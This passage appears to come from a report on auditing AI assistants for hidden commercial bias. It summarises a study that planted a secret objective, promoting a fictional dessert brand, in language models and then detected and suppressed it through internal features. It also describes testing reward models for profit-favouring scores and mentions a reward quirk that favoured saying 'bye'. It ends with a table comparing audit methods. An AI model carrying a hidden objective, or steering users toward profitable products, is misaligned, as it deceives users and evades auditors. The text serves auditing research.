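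Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, searched for hidden objectives in models' internal activity. They trained models to promote Lunaria Mousse, a fictional dessert brand, and planted two non-commercial objectives for comparison. They built a catalogue of internal features (patterns of activity that correspond to ideas or habits) from four other models, then searched each test model for activity that the catalogue didn't account for. The planted objective was the top-ranked feature in all six runs. On one of the two model families, they also tried two existing methods, which ranked it 12th and 9th.

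Suppressing the features they found reduced the planted behaviour from 100% of relevant replies to none, although it sometimes made replies generic. This could help auditors when no version of an assistant was trained without the revenue term, since they could compare its replies with the suspicious features on and off. But a bias towards profitable products might be spread over many features, in which case suppressing a few would leave some of it in place.

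The test was also easier than a real audit. Wu and Che compared conversations where the model showed its planted behaviour with conversations where it didn't, so they already knew where to look. The mousse appeared in every relevant reply, so a reader could have noticed it without special tools. The method also treats whatever the comparison models share as normal, so if all of them had learned to favour expensive products, the audit wouldn't flag another model that did the same.

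An auditor with access to the company's training system could first read the reward formula to see whether it includes margin, then give the reward model pairs of replies that differ only in which product they recommend. If replies that recommend profitable headphones score higher even when a less profitable pair suits the user better, training will encourage the assistant to steer users toward the profitable ones. An auditor could have caught Meta's goodbye problem in advance the same way, by adding "bye" to a few hundred replies and checking whether their scores rose. This test requires no users and no knowledge of the model's internal features, but it can't detect commercial influence from instructions given after training or from the choice of which version to release.

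### What each method can detect

| Method | What it detects | What it misses | Who can run it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading conversations | False claims, ignored requests, one-sided questions | Which users a slanted question harmed | Anyone with the conversations |
| Randomising which items earn money | Steering towards those items | Harm to users, and pressure to buy in general | The company, or researchers with their own shop |
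| Comparison group without the revenue term | The revenue term's effect on any recorded outcome | Bias in both versions, and harm that appears after the test ends | The company, or researchers working with it |
| Returns, regret and repeat purchases | Bad matches that users notice | Better products that users never saw | The company, or surveyors for regret |
| Letting buyers try both products | Loss compared with the other version's choice | Products that neither version recommends | The company |
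| Ad detectors | Promotional text inserted into a reply | Steering through choice, order or omission | Anyone with the replies |
| Questioning a model | Strong habits, especially in ordinary replies | Weak preferences spread over many replies | Anyone with chat access, though the best tools need more control |
| Inspecting a model's internal activity | Features that comparison models lack | Habits that all the models share | The developer, or anyone for open-weight models |
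| Testing the reward model | Commercial preferences that training will reinforce | Influence from instructions or release decisions | The developer, or an auditor it admits |
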